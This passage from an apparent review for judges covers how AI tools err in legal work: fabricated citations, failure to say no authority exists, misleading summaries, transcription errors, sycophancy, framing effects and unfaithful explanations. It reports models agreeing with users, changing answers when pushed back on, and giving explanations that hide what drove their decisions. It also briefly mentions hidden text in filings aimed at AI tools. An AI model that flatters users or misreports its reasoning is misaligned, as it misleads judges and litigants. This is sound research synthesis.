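An error can also begin with the user's question. A judge who asks why the six-month limit bars a claim has assumed that the limit applies. If it doesn't, a model may still supply reasons why the claim is barred. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a user asking why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. She joined the majority, so the model should correct the question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which concerns people without lawyers, calls a model's acceptance of a mistaken legal premise the most concerning outcome and probably the most common. Judges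 know more law than those users, but they consult a tool most often on questions they can't answer from their own knowledge.

### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that all these failures are failures of legal warrant. A claim has a warrant if some authority licenses it for this court, on this date, at this stage of this case. They write the relation as W(c, a, k), where c is the claim, a is the authority, and k is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, court, date and procedural stage. The relation holds only if the authority:

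- exists
- supports the claim
- applies in that context
- is current on the relevant date
- has the status that the output gives it, such as binding or merely persuasive

The appeal deadline shows why the definition includes context. The claim "you have 30 days," citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A), has a warrant when the opponent is a private company but not when it is the Department of Veterans Affairs. Similarly, the *Casey* answer was right in 2021 but wrong in 2023. Nothing in the citation alone could distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

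Many such errors involve partial support, where a source supports a narrower statement than the one in the output. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "your appeal is due in 30 days". A reader who compares the output with the rule can miss the error because the number 30 appears in both.

To see whether the idea could work as a test, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each. One answer applied a default rule, one refused to help, and one said only what the law supported and stated the conditions. All six default-rule answers passed checks on whether their sources existed and were relevant, but five failed on warrant. The exception was the appeal against a private company. Because they chose the questions to produce this gap and wrote the answers themselves, the exercise shows that a reviewer can apply the labels but does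 not measure how often real tools fail.

The proposal faces two serious objections. The first is that scoring takes a lot of time. The estimate is 10 to 20 minutes for a first pass at each question and another 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult ones. The proposal's reply is that quicker scoring hides the risk, and that testers could start with narrow areas such as appeal deadlines. The second objection is that lawyers disagree about what the law is. The proposed solution is to label such points as unsettled and penalise a model that presents a contested argument as settled. An argument for changing the law can still have a warrant if it states the current law accurately, is open about being an argument, and discloses the authority against it.

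Judges will recognise most of this as ordinary legal method. Separating it into conditions is useful because it shows how many are left to check after a citation check has confirmed that the source exists. The framework still requires legal knowledge, because a reviewer must know, or find out, that the 60-day rule exists before they can mark the 30-day answer wrong.

### How often models get the law wrong

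Liu and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of fabricated citations over time. They collected court filings that contained AI fabrications and inferred prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asked for an objection to a recommendation that a litigant be required to pay court fees, listed the litigant's finances, and told the model to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, each the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025.

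The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US judgments, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The hallucination rate was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). At that rate, three drafts with ten citations each would contain about two hallucinated citations on average.

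These rates are a lower bound on citation errors because they cover only the first two types in the taxonomy. A real case counted as correct even if the quotation from it was invented or it had nothing to do with the claim. Newer models also made checking more work because they put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which a judge is less likely to recognise from memory. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other judgments, whereas the median for one GPT-4o model was 105.

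Liu and colleagues describe the models as the defaults in the browser version of ChatGPT, and their account of the experiment does not mention a search step, so the rates should not be applied to a research tool that retrieves judgments from a legal database. The rates are also becoming dated, since GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. The study does show that a newer model is not automatically safer.

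Without retrieval, language models can get most holdings wrong, as an older set of answers shows. In a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, models had to state the main holding of a case from little more than its citation. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of those answers against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The original study had labelled 115 of the 300 as free of hallucination because the model gave consistent answers when asked twice. A model can evidently repeat the same mistake, so agreement between two answers is poor evidence that either is correct.

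Retrieval helps, but in the best-known test of commercial products, published by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, legal research tools with retrieval still gave incorrect or misgrounded answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Some vendors had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. The test covered an earlier generation of products, so it is weak evidence of the error rate of the versions on sale in December 2026. It also does not show that legal research tools are less reliable than chatbots, because it counted answers, while the 6.57% figure for GPT-5.1 counts citations. One answer can contain several citations, and it can be wrong even when all of them are real.

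Errors from commercial tools still reach courts. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them (*Mercante v. Tarzia*, cited in Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*).

Measured rates of invented citations also depend on the list of sources that the researcher treats as complete. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions on Ukrainian law to four commercial models and checked every statute they cited against a database built from court decisions, counting a reference as real if at least one decision had cited it. When the database held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the references seemed to be invented. Ten weeks later it held 331 million, and the figure for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%. All 54 references that the small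 database had flagged were to real provisions.

Even the large database left four references unmatched. Two were invented, since their article numbers went past the end of the code. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov, who works for a legal AI company in Kyiv, could not classify the fourth but suspects it was a repealed provision. A failed search can therefore mean fabrication, repeal or a gap in the database. The same caution applies in the United States, where CourtListener could not find 2,854 of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT's release.

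Ovcharov's measure does not test whether a cited article supports the answer or was in force at the time, so the 0.1% to 1.1% is not the rate at which models get Ukrainian law wrong. A code numbers its articles in sequence, so almost any number within the range belongs to a real article, even if it is the wrong one.

### When no authority supports the claim

Sometimes the correct answer is that no case, or none of the documents found, supports the point. Language models are bad at giving this answer, and Demir tested how bad they are at it in October 2026.

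The test used 5,314 multiple-choice questions from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US judgments. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites a case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model has to choose the missing holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is correct. In 1,670 questions, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

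In one passage, a court said it would not introduce a remedy merely because it looked better for the appellant in hindsight, citing *In re Bernal*. When the true holding was removed, all six text-writing language models chose the substitute, a statement from an unrelated case about the timing of claims and remedies.

Of those six models, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest error rate on the 1,670 questions without a correct holding, picking a wrong one in 37.8% of them. The rate was 67.1% for GPT-6 Luna, 81.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 85.6% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. Demir also tested four decision models, a new kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev had the lowest error rate of the four, at 30.1%. But it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the questions where the right holding was on the list, while the text-writing models did so in fewer than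 8%. An AI's answer that no authority exists is therefore no more conclusive than a citation it gives.

Demir, following an argument by Kalai and colleagues, attributes the tendency to guess partly to how developers train and grade models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a 20% chance of being right can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining. But suppose that in court a wrong citation does five times as much harm as an unnecessary search by a clerk, a ratio Demir uses for illustration. If the model's best candidate is right with probability p, and otherwise no candidate is right, answering has an expected harm of 5(1 − p) and abstaining has an expected harm of p. Answering is better only when p is above five-sixths, or about 83%, so a model that has learned to answer at 20% will cite far too often for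 a court.

The exact percentages will not carry over to judicial work. Most of the models were small and cheap, and Demir ran the text-writing models at the lowest reasoning setting each offered, so stronger models with more time to work may abstain more reliably. On the other hand, the test offered "none of these" as an explicit option, which an ordinary request for supporting authority does not. The test also imitates a common situation in which a retrieval system returns the closest passages it can find, even though the controlling case is not in the database, and the model has to reject even the closest match.

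Refusing every question would not solve the problem. In the exercise by Taranukhin and Shwartz, all six refusals failed because each withheld useful information that the law supported. In one question, a tenant whose landlord would not repair the heating asked about the deadline for a claim but did not say where the home was. A good answer explains the usual steps for requesting repairs, asks for the location and the date of the tenant's notice, and gives no deadline until the tenant provides them. A model that replies "30 days" has made up a rule without citing anything, so checking its citations would not reveal the error.

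### What the count of court cases measures

Most news reports on AI errors in court rely on *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It listed 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him on November 23, 2026. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some in which the use of AI was only alleged, which he describes as a judgment call. The database does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

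The count has grown quickly, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to the date of Robert's article. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the number of affected filings was growing year over year. The quarterly decline is compatible with that growth, since Demir found that more than half of the matters listed on October 19 (1,264 of 2,203) dated from 2026. The latest decline may also shrink as courts rule on filings they have already received and Charlotin finds the decisions.

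Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. Comparing countries is just as risky, because US coverage is particularly strong. Robert notes that American court records are easier to obtain. A separate tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee had reached 100 UK cases, both suspected and confirmed, by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Hicks adds that most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, so it mainly describes what parties file and is a poor guide to what judges and their staff produce.

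Charlotin told Robert that he does not find the number of cases especially high and does not regard hallucinations as a serious problem. That view is reasonable for invented cases, which opponents and clerks can detect with a search, but it is less reassuring about other errors. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. Such an error enters the database only if somebody reads the authority, notices the mismatch and persuades a court to mention it. An overlooked exception or a missing precedent is even less likely to be recorded, because a court that noticed it would probably treat it as ordinary bad research.

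## How do AI outputs get the facts of a case wrong?

An AI-generated memo can state the law correctly and still lead to the wrong decision if it applies the law to facts that aren't in the record. Much of this risk comes from summaries, because people use them to avoid reading the full document.

### How a summary can mislead

The most basic factual error is an invented detail. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that police in Hertfordshire, England, tried out for turning interview transcripts into witness statements. One statement gave a woman "average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. The detail is believable because witness statements often include a description. Correcting it doesn't fully undo the damage, because the police should list the faulty draft among their unused material, and the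 defence can then use it to suggest that the witness has changed her story.

Some invented facts are more serious. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils. Social Work Today quotes one of them, whose AI tool had recorded signs of suicidal thinking in a client who never mentioned the subject. These interviews show that such errors happen, but not how often. Courts have made similar errors, as in a US order that named parties and cited declarations that were not in the case.

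A summary can also distort real testimony by changing how certain it is or who it came from. Suppose a landlord testifies, "A neighbour told me the tenant broke the door, I think in March," and the summary reads, "The tenant broke the door in March." This turns a neighbour's allegation into a fact and an uncertain date into a firm one. If the summary also names the tenant as the source, the allegation becomes a confession. Mistakes about who said what can begin when software transcribes the recording, because it has to work out where one speaker stops and the next begins. Calder and colleagues warn that using a general language model to tidy up a transcript can add new errors of this kind.

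AI summaries tend to drop contradictions because they turn testimony into one coherent story. If a driver testifies in the morning that his car had stopped and in the afternoon that it was still rolling, a summary that includes only the first answer hides a reason to doubt him. Rewriting can also create false agreement between witnesses. Calder and colleagues point out that a language model may make two police officers' statements nearly identical, which lets the defence suggest collusion.

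Omissions can follow a pattern. A model's safety filters may remove swearing from a transcript even when the exact words matter to the offence. Social Work Today describes a study of care records from an English local authority, in which some models consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's. An official who reads summaries one at a time would be unlikely to notice this bias.

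### One missing sentence

The following case is invented. A woman applies for asylum, and the transcript of her interview contains this answer:

> The police in our town said they would arrest me again, so I went to my cousin in the capital. I stayed four months. Nobody hurt me there. In the last week two officers from our town came to the flat and asked for me by name, but I was at work. After that I left the country.

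An AI tool produces this summary:

> The applicant left her home town after the local police threatened to arrest her again. She stayed with a cousin in the capital for four months, where she was not harmed, and then left the country.

Many countries refuse asylum to people who could reasonably live in safety elsewhere in their own country. Suppose an AI summary of an applicant's answer includes her four quiet months in the capital but omits that the police had tracked her down there. An official who relies on the summary would refuse her claim because she seems able to live safely in the capital, but would grant it after reading her full answer.

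Every statement in the summary is true, so a reader who checked them one by one against the transcript would find support for each. The gap is easy to see here because the answer is only five sentences long, but in a 50-page transcript, the police visit might come up 20 pages after the stay with the cousin.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has an AI tool called Asylum Case Summarisation that turns transcripts of such interviews into short summaries for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in two offices chosen for their availability. In May and June 2024, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without,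 and those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official used it. They found that 9% were inaccurate or incomplete and removed those from the pilot. The Home Office later reviewed a sample of decisions, found a similar share to be sound in both groups, and concluded that the tool had not affected quality. But that conclusion covers only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, and the pilot did not measure what officials decide when they receive a faulty one.

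The evaluation also could not establish whether officials relied too heavily on the summaries. None of the 11 users whom researchers asked felt that the summary had influenced a decision, but people may not notice such an influence, and all the methods relied on self-reporting. Outcomes were similar for the most common nationality, but the numbers were too small to test for differences across all groups of applicants. In the survey, which 26 of the first 60 users answered, 77% thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result.

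Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading transcripts, so the summary saves time only insofar as it replaces the record. This slightly overstates the problem, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and users did describe the summary as a refresher. However, the evaluation does not report how much of each transcript anyone read.

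All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, and results from later checks look worse than the pilot's. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed the first review. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed (about 15% of the original sample). Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tool, estimates that the sample covered about 0.3% of the cases processed in those months.

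These rates are not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the specialists may have applied a different test. Under the marking rule that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score for that alone does not fail a summary, so the summary of the invented interview might pass.

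The applicant would probably notice the missing police visit at once. But Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI to summarise their case, and Illingworth says they cannot see the summary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and AI only helps them navigate interview records and policy. It has also promised to publish updated evaluations.

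### Showing readers what is missing

Software can help by listing what a summary leaves out. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that does this for depositions, which are sworn testimony taken before a trial. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript and writes each one as a sentence that makes sense on its own, with the page and line numbers of the supporting testimony. A model then scores each fact 2 if the summary covers it fully, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all. The user sees the missing and partly covered facts and can click through to the testimony.

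The prototype also flags claims with weak support. One AI summary valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The deposition supported the amount but did not specify life insurance, so the software marked the citation as insufficient. It also marked the citation as accurate, which could reassure a user in a hurry. A separate screen compares two summaries of one deposition and highlights which facts appear in both, in only one or in neither.

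Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines each. They do not report how many facts the extraction step missed, or whether lawyers who used the tool caught more errors. The first gap is more worrying because a language model also writes the list of facts. If it omits the police visit in the asylum interview, the visit will be missing from both the summary and the list of facts the summary left out.

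A model can also miss errors when it checks a summary against its source. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests language models on Korean court work, includes a case in which the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. It rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. One model accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court had agreed with the appeal court. Another accepted a summary that had the right result but left out the evidence of incapacity and the Supreme Court's response to the appeal court. Both were small models, so stronger ones may do better.

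### Errors that enter before the summary

A summary that is faithful to a transcript can still misstate the facts if the transcript is wrong. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, tested a variant of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, even though each extract had only one speaker, recorded in a quiet room with an individual microphone.

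The usual measure of transcription accuracy, the word error rate, does not show how much an error matters. If a speaker says "I was at home", the transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both score 25%, because each has one error against four spoken words. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) warns that this measure can also miss passages a speech system has invented.

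Harrington and colleagues therefore looked at whether the errors changed the meaning. Most were substitutions, where the software wrote something different from what the speaker said. Of these, 26.5% read naturally, sounded like the original and changed its meaning. That is roughly 210 errors in about 65 minutes of speech, or about three a minute. Many would be harmless in a court case, but "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and a remark about Bradford became one about Brazil. In 17 places the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, as when "both of us" became "both of you".

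The software also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out at all, and it once skipped eleven seconds of speech. The researchers have extensive phonetic training, yet they missed several errors in their first rounds of review. Error rates will differ for other speakers and systems. The best systems on a public leaderboard have an average error rate of about 4.4%, but the test recordings include people reading aloud, which is much easier to transcribe than conversation.

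Transcription errors become harder to find once another tool has summarised the transcript, because the reviewer may check only the summary. Harrington and colleagues cite Justice Transcribe, which transcribes and summarises probation meetings in the UK. The Ministry of Justice regularly publishes estimates of the time the tool saves but does not publish any measure of its accuracy.

AI summaries of video evidence can also omit relevant events or invent content. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), 64.2% of AI summaries captured every relevant event, and only 55% of the videos had summaries free of invented content. Newer models probably do better, but someone still needs to watch body-camera footage to check a summary of it.

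Translation can also change meaning. Calder and colleagues warn that a tool may soften a witness's offensive language or misread idiom and dialect. They give examples but don't report how often these errors occur. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises a related concern about summarising asylum interviews with people whose first language is not English.

Scanned documents need character recognition, which converts a picture of a page into text. The software might read a 1 as a 7, so that a notice served on March 1 seems to date from March 7, or skip a handwritten note in the margin. An AI summary based on the extracted text will match that text, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the image of the page.

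People can also use AI to slant evidence on purpose. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also warns judges in England and Wales that filings may contain text that is invisible to human readers and meant to influence an AI tool.

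### Why a factual error can cost more than a legal one

An appeal court can find and correct many legal errors by looking up the law. If a judgment applies a 30-day limit where the statute allows 60, the appeal judges can read the statute. Factual errors are harder to correct because many appeals are limited to questions of law, and appeal judges are generally reluctant to overturn the findings of a judge who heard the witnesses. In the invented asylum case, the refusal would apply the right legal test to a plausible account of four safe months, so nothing in it would prompt an appeal judge to check the transcript.

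This argument is based on how appeals usually work, and nobody has measured the harm to compare it. Some tribunals hear the evidence again from the start, and an applicant who appeals can point to the missing sentence if she has the transcript and realises why she lost. A legal error can also do wider damage because later courts may follow it, while a wrong fact usually harms only the people in that case. But the first decision may be the only time anyone is supposed to read the whole record of their case.

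## How can AI reasoning mislead when its sources are real?

An AI memo can cite the right statute and describe the evidence accurately, yet still lead a judge to a conclusion that the statute and evidence don't require. The fault may lie in the choice of arguments, the confidence of the wording, or whatever led the model to one answer over another. A clerk will not find these faults by comparing the memo with its sources.

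### Agreeing with the person who asks

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This tendency comes partly from the ratings that developers use in training. *PARROT* (2025), a test of sycophancy, summarises an analysis of about 15,000 cases in which people chose between two answers. Matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%.

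In legal work, a sycophantic model is more likely to argue for the user's view than to flatter the user. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations, found that they adopt the client's view of the case and then use real legal knowledge to support it. A judge's question can have a similar effect even if nothing in it is false. "Was the tenant's delay unreasonable?" suggests that the delay was unreasonable, while "Was the tenant's delay excusable?" suggests that the same delay was excusable.

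*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such suggestions matter. In one example, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The right label for this problem is court procedure. Some versions of the question named that label, while others named a wrong one, such as consumer law. Across law, finance and medicine, nine models were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70% to 90% when it named the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. These were fairly small open models that had to answer at once, so stronger models with time to reason may resist such suggestions better.

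Stronger models can still change their answers when a user argues against them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested models on 15 appeals that had divided the judges who heard them, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A model first said who should win, and the user then argued for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its answer in 55% of trials. When it read an opposing argument in a new prompt that omitted its earlier answer, it departed from its original view in only 11%. Changing sides in a close case is not an error, but the gap suggests that the conversation influenced the answer more than the argument did. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed sides in about a tenth of the same conversations. A judge who challenges a chatbot may therefore learn very little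 about the law from its agreement.

Models can also rely too heavily on the documents a user supplies. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (*Sycophants in the Courtroom*, 2026) wrote 1,127 questions about how European Union laws affect one another and altered dates, scope or other details in the reference texts. The prompt allowed models to disregard misleading material, but they still relied too much on the altered texts. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and the larger ones were more susceptible. A judge who pastes in a party's brief and asks for a neutral analysis runs a similar risk, because the brief may describe a real law in a misleading way.

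### Arguing one side

If a user asks a model for reasons to reach a result, it will usually find some. Suttle and Lillis relied on this ability in their experiment, in which four models wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side of the same 15 disputes. A reader who received only one argument could not tell that the same model had produced arguments for the other side just as readily.

Suppose an official asks an AI to draft a decision refusing a restaurant permission to stay open later. The draft cites three real noise complaints and a genuine ruling that upheld a similar refusal. It leaves out a second ruling, which allowed longer hours on condition that the owner closed the terrace. The draft is competent, but it presents one side of the legal argument as a complete decision.

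A one-sided argument can be very useful to a judge who knows it is one-sided. Lawfare describes a test in which a model answered questions from the oral argument in *TikTok v. Garland*, a US case about the video app. On one question, the model's first answer for the government contained arguments that the government's lawyer developed only after a judge pressed him. A judge could use such answers to prepare for a hearing. The same test exposed a weakness when a question contained an invented holding.

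Giving a model both sides helps, but the quality of the advocacy still affects the result. Suttle and Lillis had 20 model set-ups judge pairs of opposing arguments and randomly assigned the writers to the parties, so each writer would win about half the time if only the merits mattered. The strongest writer beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judging model, and in roughly 66% to 79% when the judge was a large commercial model. Some of this effect is appropriate, since a judge should respond to a better legal argument. When only one of two copies of the same writer received the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but only by small margins. An AI summary of "the stronger position" could therefore favour a party with a weak case and a skilled drafter.

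### The same case in different words

In a close case, a small change in the prompt can switch which party the opening of a model's answer supports, even when the facts and the law stay the same. The model then writes reasons that fit that opening.

An AI model can change its answer to a legal question even when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard questions drawn from real cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. For some models this happened on as many as half of the questions.

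Newer models are more consistent, but not completely so. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no legal difference. The winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for a small model with minimal reasoning.

Suttle and Lillis attribute these reversals to order, but some may be due to chance. A model that picks its usual winner 90% of the time will contradict itself in 18% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Without any arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 picked their usual winner in 89% to 93% of runs, so chance could account for most or all of their reversals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 95% to 97%, which makes an effect of order more likely. The cause hardly matters to a judge who asks only once, because the judge never sees the other answer.

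The way a prompt describes the facts can also change an AI's recommendation. *Framing Matters* (2026) kept the facts fixed but varied how vividly the prompt described them, which values it implied and which period it focused on. On average, 28.6% of decisions flipped. A clerk who describes an eviction as "a family losing its home" may get a different recommendation from one who writes "a tenant in arrears", even though both descriptions are true.

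### Can a chatbot find the ordinary meaning of a word?

Sensitivity to wording is especially awkward when the legal question is what a word means. If a statute or contract does not define a term, courts often ask what the term means to an ordinary reader. Judges usually consult dictionaries, and some now consult chatbots.

In *Snell v. United Specialty* (2024), a child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline that a landscaper had installed in a customer's garden in Alabama. The landscaper's insurer refused to defend him against the resulting lawsuit, and the two disputed whether the job was "landscaping". A US appeal court ruled for the insurer on a different ground, because the landscaper had said in his insurance application, which formed part of the policy, that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about having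 asked ChatGPT, whose answer was that installing such a trampoline could be part of landscaping.

Newsom argued that language models learn from huge amounts of everyday writing and can consider context. They are also cheap to consult, and a judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary over another. He accepted that models make things up, that their training text underrepresents people who write little online, and that lawyers might search for a prompt that produces the answer they want. He proposed using chatbots alongside dictionaries and other traditional aids.

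The empirical objections concern whether a chatbot's answers measure ordinary meaning. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) summarises experiments by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who found that models were highly sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt and often disagreed with one another. It also cites Waldon and colleagues, who argue that the training text does not reflect natural, ordinary language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that training on vast amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model to identify ordinary meaning. Training on ratings also shapes a chatbot's replies, so they are not a simple sample of how people use a word.

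Newsom replied to part of this later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. He asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The wording varied, but the answers had a common core, and he compared the variation to differences between human speakers. That comparison has limits, because asking one model ten times is more like interviewing the same person ten times than surveying ten people.

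Some studies compare models' interpretations with those of human readers. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a study by Engel and McAdams of a classic puzzle, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. GPT's answers on whether things such as bicycles and skateboards count as vehicles matched people's answers reasonably well. In another study, by Arbel and Hoffman, models interpreted "other affiliates" in a royalty contract to include companies that became affiliates after the contract was signed. New York's highest court had interpreted the same phrase to cover only affiliates that existed at signing. Whether the models did well depends on whether the court was right.

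The park study is good evidence that a model can approximate majority usage for some familiar words. It is weaker support for asking a model about one disputed word in a live case, where slightly rewording the question may change the answer and each party has a reason to try several versions. Even a perfect measure of usage would not have settled *Snell*, because the court decided the case on the application form.

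### The simulated war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran tested how a model would decide a whole case. They repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had each heard a simulated appeal based on a real case from the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of helping forces that committed atrocities. The question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

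The experiment varied the defendant and the precedent. The defendant either regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The precedent either did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, or required it, which supported reversal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

GPT-4o followed the precedent significantly more often than chance would explain, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges' decisions did not track the precedent, but they were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the judges. In the other three combinations, GPT-4o and the judges upheld convictions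 at fairly similar rates.

On one reading, GPT-4o was the better judge. The defendant's attitude after the war has little to do with what the law on aiding a crime requires, and it should not determine whether a court convicts. GPT-4o's explanations always matched its decisions, while three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons to uphold it. Posner and Saran also cite a study of bail decisions in New York, where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. A statistical model predicted that risk so much better than the judges that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

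The other reading is that GPT-4o missed something that experienced judges rightly consider. Lawyers known as legal realists hold that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, which can prevent outcomes the public would find absurd. The precedents were also persuasive, not binding, so the judges could lawfully disagree with them. Posner and Saran favour this reading, mainly because 91 law students had decided the case much as GPT-4o did. They argue that if the model was better than the judges, then so were the students.

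That argument is weaker than it looks, because students might apply a precedent well in one exercise and still be worse at everything else a judge does. Legitimate discretion also explains this result poorly, unless a judge took the defendant's later remorse as evidence of his intentions during the war, which Posner and Saran think possible. The comparison is also limited because the judges had about an hour, and GPT-4o read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, whose full texts were too long for it. The summaries may have left out some of the details that made the defendant sympathetic.

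Posner and Saran then ran the experiment 14 more times, mostly with newer models. Twelve runs produced results closer to the students' than to the judges', and the other two both used GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents, followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy. Some other models did show an effect. For example, at one setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction.

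### Explanations that do not explain

The judges in the war crimes experiment also wrote short explanations, none of which mentioned sympathy, so a reader would have thought that only the law mattered. Language models' explanations can mislead in the same way. Training rewards explanations that read like good legal reasoning, but does not ensure that they include the factors that decided the answer.

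Posner and Saran found signs that GPT-4o's explanations didn't match what influenced its decisions. When they told it to take sympathy into account, precedent stopped making a detectable difference to its decisions, but 89% of its explanations still cited precedent. When they told it to act as a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court was right, the defendant's character affected its answers, but none of its explanations mentioned this. The direction of that effect is unclear, because the paper describes GPT-4o as kinder to the unsympathetic defendant but also as more like the judges, who were harsher on him.

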